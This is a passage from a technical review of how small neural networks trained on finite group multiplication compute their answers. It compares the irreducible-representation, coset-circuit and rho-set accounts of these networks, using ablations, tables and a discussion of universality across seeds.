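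Uniform guessing among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79. The network therefore needs the standard irrep, while the sign irrep only improves performance that is already good. The scores on S₅ roughly predict the size of this improvement. With the scores scaled to match the intact network's loss, removing the sign character lowers the margin by a third and should raise the loss to about 0.0002, compared with the measured 0.0006.

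### How the hidden layer could multiply

Step 2 is the hardest part of the algorithm to confirm. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could read it directly from the neurons. Let s and t be the signs of a and b, each 1 or −1. The seven sign neurons compute ReLU(s + t), ReLU(−s − t), ReLU(s − t) or ReLU(t − s), up to scale, and four of them are enough for a product:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

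(The paper prints plus signs throughout, which would give 2 for every input. The minus signs come from the output weights, which have opposite signs for the two kinds of neuron.)

Each neuron also produces unneeded terms. For example, if s and t are the signs of a and b, ReLU(s + t) equals ½(1 + s + t + st). Apart from the constant, the signs of a, b and ab therefore contribute equally to the neuron's activity, and the measured shares were 33.3% each.

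The useful term is much smaller in the standard neurons. The entries of ρ(a) explain 39.6% of their variance, those of ρ(b) 37.1%, and those of ρ(ab) only 11.3%. None of these explains the remaining 12.1%. The large shares for ρ(a) and ρ(b) are expected because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 term adds the inputs without multiplying them. Removing everything except the ρ(ab) part did not increase the loss.

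They also recovered the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But they had first projected the neurons' activity onto the space spanned by the matrices' 16 entries, and once the projected activity fills that space, some change of basis will always turn it into the exact matrices. The result therefore shows that the neurons carry all 16 entries, but not how they calculate them.

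Chughtai and colleagues suggested a way to do it. If x and y can only be −1, 0 or 1, as most entries of their matrices are, then

xy = ReLU(x + y − 1) + ReLU(−x − y − 1) − ReLU(x − y − 1) − ReLU(y − x − 1).

This formula probably does not describe the main network. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 products by the usual method and 49 by Strassen's faster one, which the paper mentions as a possibility. At four neurons per product, the network would need 256 or 196 neurons, but it had only 119. The formula also needs a constant inside each ReLU. The hidden layer had no such constants, and the embeddings, which could have supplied them, contained almost nothing besides the sign and standard irreps.

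Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe the ReLU step in GCR as a black box. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep, and attributed the same measurements to cosets.

### Seven groups and two architectures

For the universality test, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: the cyclic groups C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈, the dihedral groups D₅₉ and D₆₁ (the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides), S₅, S₆ and A₅. For each group they trained four networks without attention and four transformers, which makes 56 in total. They counted an irrep as key if its logit similarity exceeded 0.005. These are the averages over the four seeds, calculated from their results for each run:

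| Group | Elements | Key irreps, no attention | Key irreps, transformer | Logit variance explained, no attention | Logit variance explained, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 113 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 96% | 97% |
| C₁₁₈ | 118 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 98% | 98% |
| D₅₉ | 118 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 53% | 54% |
| D₆₁ | 122 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 52% | 52% |
| S₅ | 120 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 61% | 64% |
| S₆ | 720 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 49% | 52% |
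| A₅ | 60 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 48% | 51% |

In every group, the key irreps accounted for more than 90% of the embeddings and unembeddings on average. Removing them from the neurons raised the average loss on the training data to at least 5. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all the networks implement GCR.

The logits fit this conclusion well only for the cyclic groups. For the other five groups, sums of characters explain about half of the variance. The main S₅ network fit unusually well. Of the four networks without attention trained on S₅, one reached 84.8% (probably the main network) and the others reached 39%, 59% and 60%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the ReLUs, which can only approximate a matrix product. The leftover terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) overlap with the useful ones, so the output weights pick up some of both.

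If the unexplained half of the logits is a harmless by-product, a network should work without it. The team tested this by keeping only the ρ(ab) terms of the key irreps in the neurons. On S₅ without attention, the average loss fell from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the networks did not need the rest. On the cyclic groups the loss rose. For transformers on C₁₁₃ it went from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02, and in one transformer on C₁₁₈ it reached 1.0. The networks with the best-explained logits therefore depend most on something the test removed from the hidden layer. The paper states that this restriction does not affect performance, which is not accurate for the cyclic groups.

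Two replications used C₁₁₃. Reed's 2024 course project, *Replicating toy models of universality*, repeated the analyses of logits and embeddings for networks without attention and reached the same conclusion. *How a network learns a finite group* examined a transformer in which three frequencies held 94% of the embedding. The network kept 97% accuracy with those three alone, but the waves that GCR predicts explained only about 55% of its logits. Most of the rest were multiples of the same frequencies. The logits depended on a and b almost entirely through their sum, so the network was adding correctly, but the logits were not plain cosines.

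### What counts as a key irrep

A logit similarity of 0.005 corresponds to 0.0025% of the variance in the logits, so an irrep can count as key while contributing almost nothing. This inflates the number of key irreps reported for networks without attention. One such network, trained on C₁₁₃, has eleven key frequencies, in order of appearance: 7, 22, 25, 24, 36, 30, 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50. The last five are the doubles of 7, 36, 22, 24 and 25 (twice 36 is 72, which is the same frequency as 41). If they are by-products of the ReLUs, like the doubles for C₁₁₈ described earlier, the network learned only six frequencies.

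None of the four transformers trained on C₁₁₃ has both a frequency and its double among its key frequencies. Part of the gap between the two architectures on cyclic and dihedral groups may therefore come from how the team counted. But transformers also had fewer key irreps on S₅, S₆ and A₅, where doubling a frequency has no direct equivalent. This surprised Chughtai and colleagues because the transformers had more parameters. Transformers may have fewer key irreps because they multiply more matrices together on each side of their ReLUs. By the earlier weight decay argument, this would favour a few strong irreps over many weak ones.

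The transformer with the most key irreps, nine on D₆₁, had probably not finished learning. Its test loss was 0.065, more than 6,000 times that of any other transformer on the same group. Without that run, the transformers on D₆₁ would average 3.7 key irreps.

### Fifty seeds on S₅

Four seeds are too few to estimate how often each irrep appears, so Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks without attention on S₅. The sign and standard irreps were the most common. The standard-sign irrep and the two 5-dimensional irreps appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the 6-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks had two key irreps, typically sign and standard, and some had more.

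The team expected networks to learn simple irreps and measured simplicity by dimension. The smallest faithful irreps of S₅ have dimension 4, so they predicted that no network would learn a larger one and that the choice between the two irreps of dimension 4 would be arbitrary. Both predictions were wrong. Networks learned irreps of dimension 5, and they learned the standard irrep more often than the standard-sign irrep, even though the standard-sign irrep performs better for the same total weight.

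Margin size and starting weights also fail to explain which irreps are most common, because either alone would favour large irreps. For logits of equal overall size, the margin is 2 or 3 for the irreps of dimension 4, but it is 4 for both irreps of dimension 5 and 5 for the irrep of dimension 6. The irrep of dimension 6 also makes up an expected 30% of a random embedding, compared with 0.8% for the sign irrep. The neurons trained on S₄ in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* did favour large irreps, but their weight vectors had a fixed length, whereas in the S₅ networks weight decay penalises every irrep that needs more weight than its benefit justifies. Wu and colleagues later explained the ranking by the number of neurons each irrep needs.

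Dimension still partly predicts which irreps networks learn if the differences in dimension are large. S₆ has irreps of dimension 1, 5, 9, 10 and 16, and all the key irreps in the eight networks trained on it have dimension 1 or 5.

The number of neurons did not noticeably affect which irreps appeared. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment with 32 to 256 neurons. The small networks often failed to generalise, but those that succeeded used similar irreps. Some small networks dropped the sign irrep late in training and learned a larger one in its place.

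### The order of learning

Networks trained on S₅ consistently learned the sign irrep first. The main network, trained for 250,000 steps, learned it around step 250 and the standard irrep around step 50,000. The sign irrep is easy to learn but only narrows the answer to half the group, and even networks that never generalised learned it early. An irrep learned late can visibly change the course of training. In one run the test loss fell, stayed level while the network learned a 5-dimensional irrep around step 100,000, and then fell again.

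The order on other groups was less regular. All four networks without attention trained on A₅ learned at least one irrep before another of lower dimension. For example, two learned the irrep of dimension 4 before those of dimension 3. Two networks trained on D₆₁ learned six or seven irreps of dimension 2 before the sign representation, which has dimension 1.

*How a network learns a finite group* found a steadier order of learning on the dicyclic group of 104 elements. Twelve of its 25 irreps of dimension 2 can be written with real matrices, while the other 13 are quaternionic and need complex numbers. In 94 of 105 runs, the quaternionic irreps became prominent at the same time as the real ones or later, with a median delay of about 10,500 passes through the data. The networks' weights are real, and a quaternionic irrep of dimension 2 takes 4 × 4 matrices when written with real numbers, so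 by this measure the smaller irreps again came first.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives from theory the order in which its networks learn irreps. The networks learn them one at a time, according to how strongly each is present in the vectors that encode the group elements. The theory covers neurons with polynomial activations, so it does not directly apply to the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues.

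### Weak universality and the periodic table

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality and contradict strong universality. They saw the same algorithm in every network, but which irreps the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed. They report that this happened even when the training data were identical, which would leave the initial weights as the only source of variation.

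The four S₅ transformers provide clear evidence against strong universality. Each learned the sign irrep and one other, which was the standard irrep in two runs and the standard-sign irrep in the other two. No relabelling exchanges the standard and standard-sign irreps. All four networks had test losses below 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The evidence for weak universality is less secure because it depends on the claim that every network carries out step 2 of GCR, which the experiments confirmed in detail only for the sign irrep. The experiments establish more firmly that each network's weights and neurons concentrate on a few irreps.

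The abstract calls the circuits in a given network "arbitrary", as does the abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*. This is too strong for S₅, where sign and standard appeared in most runs and the irrep of dimension 6 appeared in none of 50. The outcome is random, but some results are much more likely than others. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem calculating the probability that a network learns each set of irreps, given the group, the number of neurons and the strength of weight decay. A theorem that solved this problem would have to reproduce the lists that Chughtai and colleagues published.

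Even without strong universality, Chughtai and colleagues hope that real tasks could have a "periodic table" of features, an idea Olah and colleagues had raised, with each network using only some of its entries. One network is not enough to fill in the table, since the main S₅ network used only two of the six nontrivial irreps. They therefore recommend studying many networks that differ only in their seeds, and suggest starting with MultiBERTs, a public collection of such language models.

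The S₅ experiment also shows how such a table could remain incomplete. Someone who catalogued the features of all 50 networks without knowing representation theory would have found five nontrivial irreps and had no reason to suspect a sixth. Chughtai and colleagues knew the sixth existed because the irreps of S₅ are all known, unlike the features of a language model.

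## The correction: networks that track cosets of subgroups

Stander and colleagues repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiment on S₅ and S₆ but concluded that the networks use what they call the coset circuit rather than GCR. In this mechanism, the network uses the inputs' cosets to rule out cosets for the product until only one answer remains.

Their networks had one hidden layer and no attention. They trained 128 seeds with 128 hidden neurons each for S₅, and 100 seeds with 256 hidden neurons each for S₆. They first used the group Fourier transform to look for irreps in the weights. When they plotted the left lookup table of one neuron in an S₅ network, they saw a different pattern. The table's 120 entries had only about six distinct values, one for each coset of F₂₀, a subgroup with 20 elements.

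### Sign neurons

The simplest coset neurons use A₅, the subgroup of even permutations. Its only other coset is the set of odd permutations. In one typical neuron, the left table has the value −x for every even permutation and x for every odd one, and the right table has the opposite signs. The neuron adds the two values and applies the ReLU:

| a | b | Product ab | Left value | Right value | Sum | Output |
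|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | −x | x | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | x | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | x | x | 2x | 2x |
| Even | Odd | Odd | −x | −x | −2x | 0 |

A positive output means the product is odd. An output of zero is ambiguous, because the ReLU removes the −2x in the last row. A second neuron with all signs reversed detects that case, and together the two separate odd products from even ones without error.

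Chughtai and colleagues had found the same calculation in their sign neurons, in the form ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s). The two accounts match for these neurons, because a permutation's sign and its coset of A₅ each determine the other, but they differ for all the others.

### Neurons for other subgroups

If we know which cosets of A₅ contain a and b, we know which one contains ab. The only other subgroups of S₅ with this property are the whole group and the trivial subgroup, but pairs of subgroups have a weaker version of it.

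Let H₁ be the 24 permutations of the numbers 1 to 5 that leave 1 in place, and H₅ the 24 that leave 5 in place. In the paper's examples, ab means applying a first and then b. A right coset of H₁ then consists of all permutations that send 1 to the same number, and a left coset of H₅ consists of all permutations that send the same number to 5. If a sends 1 to 3 and b sends 3 to 5, ab sends 1 to 5. If b instead sends a different number to 5, ab could be any of the 96 permutations that do not send 1 to 5.

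A neuron for the pair (H₁, H₅) detects whether the two cosets match. Its left table has the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, depending on where a sends 1. Its right table has the same values with opposite signs, depending on which number b sends to 5. These are the sums before the ReLU, called pre-activations:

| | b sends 1 to 5 (−4) | b sends 2 to 5 (−2) | b sends 3 to 5 (0) | b sends 4 to 5 (2) | b sends 5 to 5 (4) |
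|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sends 1 to 1 (4) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| a sends 1 to 2 (2) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| a sends 1 to 3 (0) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a sends 1 to 4 (−2) | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| a sends 1 to 5 (−4) | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when ab sends 1 to 5, so a positive output rules out all 24 permutations that send 1 to 5. A zero output is again ambiguous, more so than for the sign neuron. The ReLU outputs zero in 15 of the 25 cells, and ab sends 1 to 5 in only five of those, although the paper describes a zero as meaning that the product is probably in the coset. As before, a partner neuron with reversed signs removes the ambiguity. Trained networks had between one and 15 neurons for each such coset, with a median of about four.

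The same construction works for other subgroups. H₁ and H₅ are conjugate, meaning that H₅ = g⁻¹H₁g for some element g, here the swap of 1 and 5. For any subgroup H and its conjugate K = g⁻¹Hg, the right coset Hg equals the left coset gK. Each right coset Hx can be paired with the left coset x⁻¹gK, because multiplying any element of Hx by any element of x⁻¹gK gives an element of Hg. A neuron can therefore give the two cosets in each pair opposite values, which add up to zero.

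### From cosets to an answer

There are 25 pairs (Hᵢ, Hⱼ), one for each statement of the form "ab sends i to j". For any product ab, exactly five are true. If ab is 54321, the permutation that reverses the order, the true statements are that it sends 1 to 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 3, 4 to 2 and 5 to 1. The neurons for these five pairs have zero output, and this pattern of zeros identifies the permutation.

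The output weights turn the pattern into logits. When a neuron for (H₁, H₅) is active, it lowers the logits of the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5 and raises the others. Suppose that each pair has a perfect switch, which subtracts one point from every permutation in its coset when the product is outside that coset. The right answer, 54321, loses nothing. The candidate 54312 matches it in the first three positions but not the last two, so it loses two points, and a candidate that matches it in no position loses five.

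### How closely neurons follow cosets

To find out which subgroup a neuron uses, Stander and colleagues defined the coset concentration of a table f for a subgroup H as

C_H(f) = Σ Var[f | gH] / Var[f],

where the sum runs over the cosets gH and Var[f | gH] is the variance of f within one coset. If f is constant on every coset, the result is zero. They calculated it for every subgroup and took the smallest value. (The search has to leave out the subgroup that contains only the identity, because its cosets have one element each and every table would score zero.)

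The whole group has only one coset and always scores 1, so a score below 1 means that some smaller subgroup fits better than the whole group. This threshold is strict because the formula adds the variances instead of averaging them. A random table on S₅ would score about 2 for A₅ and more for the other subgroups. The F₂₀ neuron mentioned earlier scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps, although the differences between its six cosets already accounted for about half of its variance. After 130,000 steps, its score was below 10⁻⁵.

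Across the 128 networks for S₅ and the 100 for S₆, over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority scored below 10⁻⁶, according to the paper. Scores fell sharply at about the time a network generalised, which happened at different steps for different seeds.

The team then removed every neuron that scored 1 or more. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 networks for S₅, and in the other two it fell to 99% and 98%. This is weak evidence because fewer than 1% of neurons scored that high, or about one per network. Stricter thresholds give better evidence. Removing all neurons above 10⁻⁵ took out 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks kept 100% accuracy. At 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 neurons and still made no mistakes, although many others failed. Those failures are not evidence of a second mechanism, because a neuron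 that scores just above 10⁻⁷ is still almost perfectly constant on cosets.

*The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, later reported that neurons in networks trained on dihedral groups also concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets.

### Changing the networks on purpose

Stander and colleagues also altered trained networks in ways that should have predictable effects on a coset circuit. These are the averages over the 128 networks for S₅:

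| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
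| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

Swapping the embeddings reduces accuracy to chance, because the left embedding depends on right cosets and the right embedding on left cosets. Reversing the sign of one embedding pushes accuracy below chance. In the sign neuron, for example, the two embeddings' values normally cancel for even products, but after the reversal they add up to 2x or −2x, so the neuron becomes active for products where it should be inactive. The network then gives the correct answer a very low probability. Reversing both signs does not reduce accuracy, because values that cancelled before still cancel.

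Replacing ReLU with the absolute value makes every negative sum positive. Each neuron is then zero only when the product is in its coset, so it no longer needs a partner. This change reduced the loss by a factor of about five million. The noise experiments test whether zero is the dividing line. Noise with a mean of 1 pushes many zero sums above zero, which wrongly rules out the right coset, whereas noise with a mean of −1 mostly weakens correct signals. As expected, noise with a mean of 1 did more damage.

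The networks therefore respond to the tests as coset circuits should. This would be stronger evidence if networks with other algorithms responded differently, but Wu and colleagues later found the same pattern in networks for addition modulo 53, a group with no nontrivial proper subgroups.

### The case against GCR

Stander and colleagues reviewed the four main pieces of evidence for GCR. They accepted that the logits correlate with characters and that removing the weights for the key irreps ruins performance, but argued that coset circuits explain both findings equally well. The same weights carry the coset information, so removing them would ruin performance under either account.

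They could not replicate the other two. They found no evidence that the embeddings store representation matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They did find that the weights concentrate on a few irreps, and they proved that cosets can lead to this. A table that is constant on the cosets of H can contain only the irreps that make up the representation in which the group permutes those cosets. The table below shows, for five subgroups of S₅, how the function that marks membership in the subgroup divides among the irreps after its average is subtracted. D₅ is the group of ten symmetries of a pentagon, and A and B are the two 5-dimensional irreps.

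| Subgroup | Elements | Sign | Standard | Standard-sign | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | 60 | 100% | – | – | – | – |
| S₄ (such as H₁) | 24 | – | 100% | – | – | – |
| F₂₀ | 20 | – | – | – | – | 100% |
| A₄ | 12 | 11% | 44% | 44% | – | – |
| D₅ | 10 | 9% | – | – | 45% | 45% |

A network whose neurons follow the cosets of H₁ to H₅ will therefore appear to use the standard irrep.

For these neurons, the coset account and GCR disagree less than they seem to. The 5 × 5 permutation matrix of ab has a 1 in row i and column j exactly when ab sends i to j, so its 25 entries correspond to the 25 pairs (Hᵢ, Hⱼ). These permutation matrices combine the standard irrep with the trivial one, which may be why Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices of the standard irrep from the neurons. A coset circuit gets the information in the matrix product by checking whether two cosets match,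 without multiplying any matrices.

Stander and colleagues also list four findings that GCR does not predict:

- **Tables with few values.** GCR allows a neuron's table to be any weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a). Most such sums have far more than five or six distinct values, so GCR gives no reason for neurons to be constant on cosets.
- **More subgroups than irreps.** The gap already seen in S₅ widens in larger groups. S₁₂ has more than ten billion subgroups but only 77 irreps. A description in terms of subgroups therefore cannot be a translation of one in terms of irreps.
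- **Output weights grouped by coset.** Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate, such as H₁ and H₂, the average was −0.002. GCR treats neurons with the same irrep alike, but the networks group them by coset.
- **The effect of the absolute value.** GCR gives no obvious reason for the loss to fall when the absolute value replaces ReLU.

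The first and third are the most persuasive, because they describe structure in the weights that GCR does not explain. The last is weak, because the absolute value is also the useful part of ReLU in networks for modular addition.

The coset account does not explain why each trained neuron for A₄ or D₅ used only one irrep. According to the table, a neuron for these groups could mix several, but the trained neurons' values on the different cosets make the other irreps cancel. Stander and colleagues have no explanation for this, but suggest that it may be related to the margin maximisation that Morwani and colleagues studied.

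### Why counting cosets looks like a character

Coset circuits produce nearly the same score as GCR, χ(abc⁻¹), by counting.

With perfect switches, a candidate c loses one point for each number that c and ab send to different places, so its score is highest when the two permutations share as many cosets as possible. If c and ab send a number to the same place, abc⁻¹ leaves that number in place. The count of shared cosets is therefore how many numbers abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which equals the character of the standard irrep plus one. For the right answer, the count is 5 and the character is 4. For 54312 in the earlier example, the count is 3 and the character is 2.

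Stander and colleagues prove a more general version for subgroups whose cosets involve only one irrep besides the trivial one. One such subgroup of S₅ is F₂₀, which has six conjugates. Counting the shared cosets of these six conjugates gives one plus the character of irrep B.

Characters fit the logits of Chughtai and colleagues' networks on S₅ only moderately well, whereas exact GCR would produce a perfect fit. This may be because real neurons are not perfect switches. In the table of pre-activations for (H₁, H₅), the sum can have absolute value 2, 4, 6 or 8 when the product is outside the coset, so the logits of some wrong answers are lowered more than others. Suppose that all 25 pairs have such a neuron and its partner, with the same five values and equal output weights. The right answer still has the highest logit, but a short calculation shows that the standard character explains only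 53% of the variance in the logits, which is within the range for Chughtai and colleagues' networks.

### What varies between seeds

Every network had a few sign neurons, but never many, since the sign alone cannot identify the answer. Every network also had at least a few coset neurons for the subgroups that leave one object in place (S₄ in S₅, and S₅ in S₆). When a network relied mainly on one kind of subgroup, it was usually this one. The other subgroups varied from run to run. Many networks combined several kinds of subgroup, often including some with only one or two neurons.

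This fits the 50-seed experiment of Chughtai and colleagues, in which sign and standard were the most common irreps, because neurons for A₅ use the sign irrep and neurons for S₄ use the standard irrep. But Stander and colleagues found that the circuits for D₅ used irrep A in some runs and irrep B in others. They regard these circuits as the same because both detect matching cosets of the same subgroup, whereas a count of irreps would include two different features. On this view, counting irreps overstates how much networks vary.

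Changing the irrep does change what the neuron can detect, though, even if the mechanism is the same. F₂₀ contains D₅, and a table that is constant on the cosets of D₅ and uses only irrep B is also constant on the larger cosets of F₂₀, so it has at most six distinct values. With irrep A, the table can have twelve, in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, so it also distinguishes even permutations from odd ones.

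The same ambiguity affects the four S₅ transformers that split evenly between the standard and standard-sign irreps. Tables for either irrep can be constant on the cosets of A₄, so a description by subgroup could assign all four networks the same feature. Such a description may reduce the number of differences between seeds, but the networks' logits would still differ, because the two characters give different scores to wrong answers that are one swap away from the right one.

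## A combined account, and why some representations recur more often

Chughtai and colleagues could not show how ReLU neurons perform the matrix multiplication in GCR. Stander and colleagues did not work out why a neuron in the coset circuit takes its particular values on its cosets, or how large its output weights should be. Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on S₅ and found a description that covers both GCR and the coset circuit. In their account, an irrep's matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, and each neuron compares two of those vectors.

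### Vectors that the matrices permute

The standard irrep of S₅ comes from the matrices that permute five coordinates. It acts on the four-dimensional space of vectors whose coordinates add up to zero. Subtracting the average from a vector with a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere gives a vector bᵢ in this space, so b₁ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The five vectors b₁ to b₅ point in evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a tetrahedron but with five corners in four dimensions. A permutation that sends j to i turns bⱼ into bᵢ.

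Wu and colleagues define a ρ-set as a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute among themselves. They recovered the corners of a tetrahedron for S₄ and the 12 corners of an icosahedron for A₅ from the weights of trained networks.

An irrep has many ρ-sets, because applying all its matrices to any vector produces one. For S₅, most vectors produce a set of 120 vectors. The vector b₁ produces a set of only five, because 24 of the 120 rearrangements leave it unchanged. Those 24 form H₁, the subgroup from the earlier example of a coset neuron.

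### The circuit

Wu and colleagues call the inputs x and y and the candidate answer z, which frees the letters a and b for vectors. Each neuron belongs to a pair (b, b′) of members of the ρ-set. All neurons in a circuit also share one further vector, a. Up to scale, a neuron's three tables are

left: b·ρ(x)a,  right: −a·ρ(y)b′,  output: −b·ρ(z)b′,

where the dot stands for the dot product. The circuit has at least one neuron for every pair, including the pairs in which b and b′ are equal. Together they give z the score

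f(z) = −Σ [b·ρ(z)b′] · ReLU(b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′),

summed over all pairs. As b runs through the ρ-set, ρ(x)b runs through the same vectors in a different order, and so does ρ(y⁻¹)b′ for b′. We can therefore write ρ(x)b in place of b and ρ(y⁻¹)b′ in place of b′ without changing the sum. The matrices of x and y then cancel inside the ReLU, which leaves

f(z) = −Σ [b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] · ReLU(a·(b − b′)).

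The score now depends on the inputs and the candidate only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. So every input pair produces the same 120 scores, assigned to the candidates in a different order, and the margin is the same for every pair. GCR's character score has this property too.

The last step is to show why the right answer gets the highest score. Let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where z is the candidate answer. For the standard irrep, bᵢ·ρ(g)bⱼ is 0.8 if g sends j to i and −0.2 otherwise. The −0.2 contributes the same amount to every candidate's score, so only the pairs where g sends j to i affect the ranking. If the five objects sit at heights a·b₁ to a·b₅, a candidate's score drops by one point for every unit of height by which g moves an object upwards. For the right answer, g moves nothing, so its score doesn't drop and no candidate can score higher.

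With heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the values from the earlier coset example, some of the losses are:

| What x⁻¹zy⁻¹ does | Points lost | Standard character |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (right answer) | 0 | 4 |
| Swaps 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swaps 1 and 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Swaps 1 and 2, and 3 and 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Swaps 1 and 5, and 2 and 4 | 12 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues prove that for irreps like the standard one, no candidate scores higher than the right answer, for any vector a. Two objects at equal heights would produce a tie, however, because swapping them would not lower the score.

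The standard character has the same value for all ten single swaps, but the circuit's penalty is four times as large for some swaps as for others. With these heights, the character explains 53% of the variance in the scores, the same share as for the coset neurons with their partners.

The description also shows that the partner neurons are unnecessary. A coset neuron's zero output was ambiguous, and a second neuron with reversed signs resolved the ambiguity. In the complete circuit, the objects' total upward movement equals their total downward movement, so counting the upward moves is enough and twenty-five neurons can replace fifty.

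For the sign irrep, networks use a method that needs fewer neurons. If s and t are the signs of x and y, then ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s) = 1 − st. Two neurons compute the left-hand side, and the output bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit, removes the 1.

### How the two earlier accounts fit together

A neuron's table in this circuit has the form f(g) = a·ρ(g)b, where some elements besides the identity leave b unchanged. Wu and colleagues call this a projected ρ-set. The table is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because multiplying g on the right by an element that leaves b unchanged does not change ρ(g)b.

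The converse also holds. Suppose a table is constant on the cosets of a subgroup H and contains only the irrep ρ. We can assign each coset its own basis vector and let the group permute these vectors as it permutes the cosets. The table's value at g is then the dot product of a fixed list of the table's values on the cosets and the basis vector to which g moves the first coset. This space splits into irreps, and only the part that belongs to ρ contributes, because the table contains only ρ. The table's value at g is therefore the dot product of a fixed vector and ρ(g)b, where b is the projection of the first basis vector onto that part. The projections of all the basis vectors form a ρ-set.

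This proof assumes that ρ occurs only once in the decomposition of the space. If ρ occurs several times, the table can be a sum of several such terms. In trained neurons, the coefficients that turn the entries of ρ(g) into the table form a rank-one matrix, so the table has only one term.

Each of the earlier teams had found half of the condition, but neither half is enough alone. The standard character contains only one irrep, but it is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than the identity. The indicator function of A₄ mixes three nontrivial irreps, even though it is constant on the cosets of A₄.

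*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives theoretical support for part of this picture. It proves that, for squaring neurons, training leads to a single irrep per neuron and to coefficient matrices of rank one. The output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices, a relation that Wu and colleagues had measured in ReLU networks. The theorem does not explain the cosets, because it allows b to be any vector, including one that only the identity fixes. Something else, perhaps the limited number of neurons, must favour the small sets.

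### Why the standard irrep beats standard-sign

Wu and colleagues offer a reason why networks on S₅ learn the standard irrep more often than standard-sign, although both have dimension 4. They point to the number of neurons in a complete circuit, which is the square of the size of the ρ-set. In the standard-sign irrep, odd rearrangements also reverse the direction of a vector, so the smallest ρ-set contains the five vectors and their negatives. These are the smallest sets for all the nontrivial irreps, with A and B again the two of dimension 5:

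| Irrep | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 2, with the cheaper method |
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| B | 6 | 36 |
| Standard-sign | 10 | 100 |
| A | 10 | 100 |
| Dimension 6 | 20 | 400 |

(One list in the paper gives 12 for irrep A. Another of its lists contains a set of ten.)

According to Wu and colleagues, the order of these sizes matches the order of the rates in the 50-seed experiment. The match is clear at the two ends, where sign and standard were the most common and the irrep of dimension 6, which never appeared, would need more than three times the 128 neurons available. It is weaker in the middle, where irrep B needs about a third as many neurons as A or standard-sign, yet all three appeared at roughly equal rates.

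One possible reason the number of neurons matters, even though weight decay penalises the size of the weights, is that every pair needs at least one neuron. This explanation is not from the paper. If 128 neurons were assigned to pairs at random, they would usually cover all 25 pairs for the standard irrep but miss about 28 of the 100 for standard-sign. Training would then have to move neurons from crowded pairs to empty ones, or the circuit would be incomplete.

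Other results suggest that neuron counts are not a general explanation. Chughtai and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 256 neurons and found little change in which irreps appeared, even though a 32-neuron network is too small for a complete standard-sign circuit. Of the four S₅ transformers, two learned standard and two learned standard-sign.

A₅ is a sharper test because ρ-set size and dimension lead to opposite predictions there. The smallest ρ-sets have 5 vectors for the irrep of dimension 4, 6 for the irrep of dimension 5, and 12 for each of the two irreps of dimension 3. If irreps that need fewer neurons are learned more often, those of dimension 3 should be the rarest. They were the most common in the eight A₅ networks of Chughtai and colleagues. Eight runs are too few to decide between the two explanations, but they fit the original guess about dimension better than the later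 one about neuron count.

The starting weights also matter, since they gave larger irreps an advantage in the wide S₄ networks described earlier. A full theory, which Levine lists as an open problem, would have to account for both the starting weights and how hard it is to complete a circuit.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

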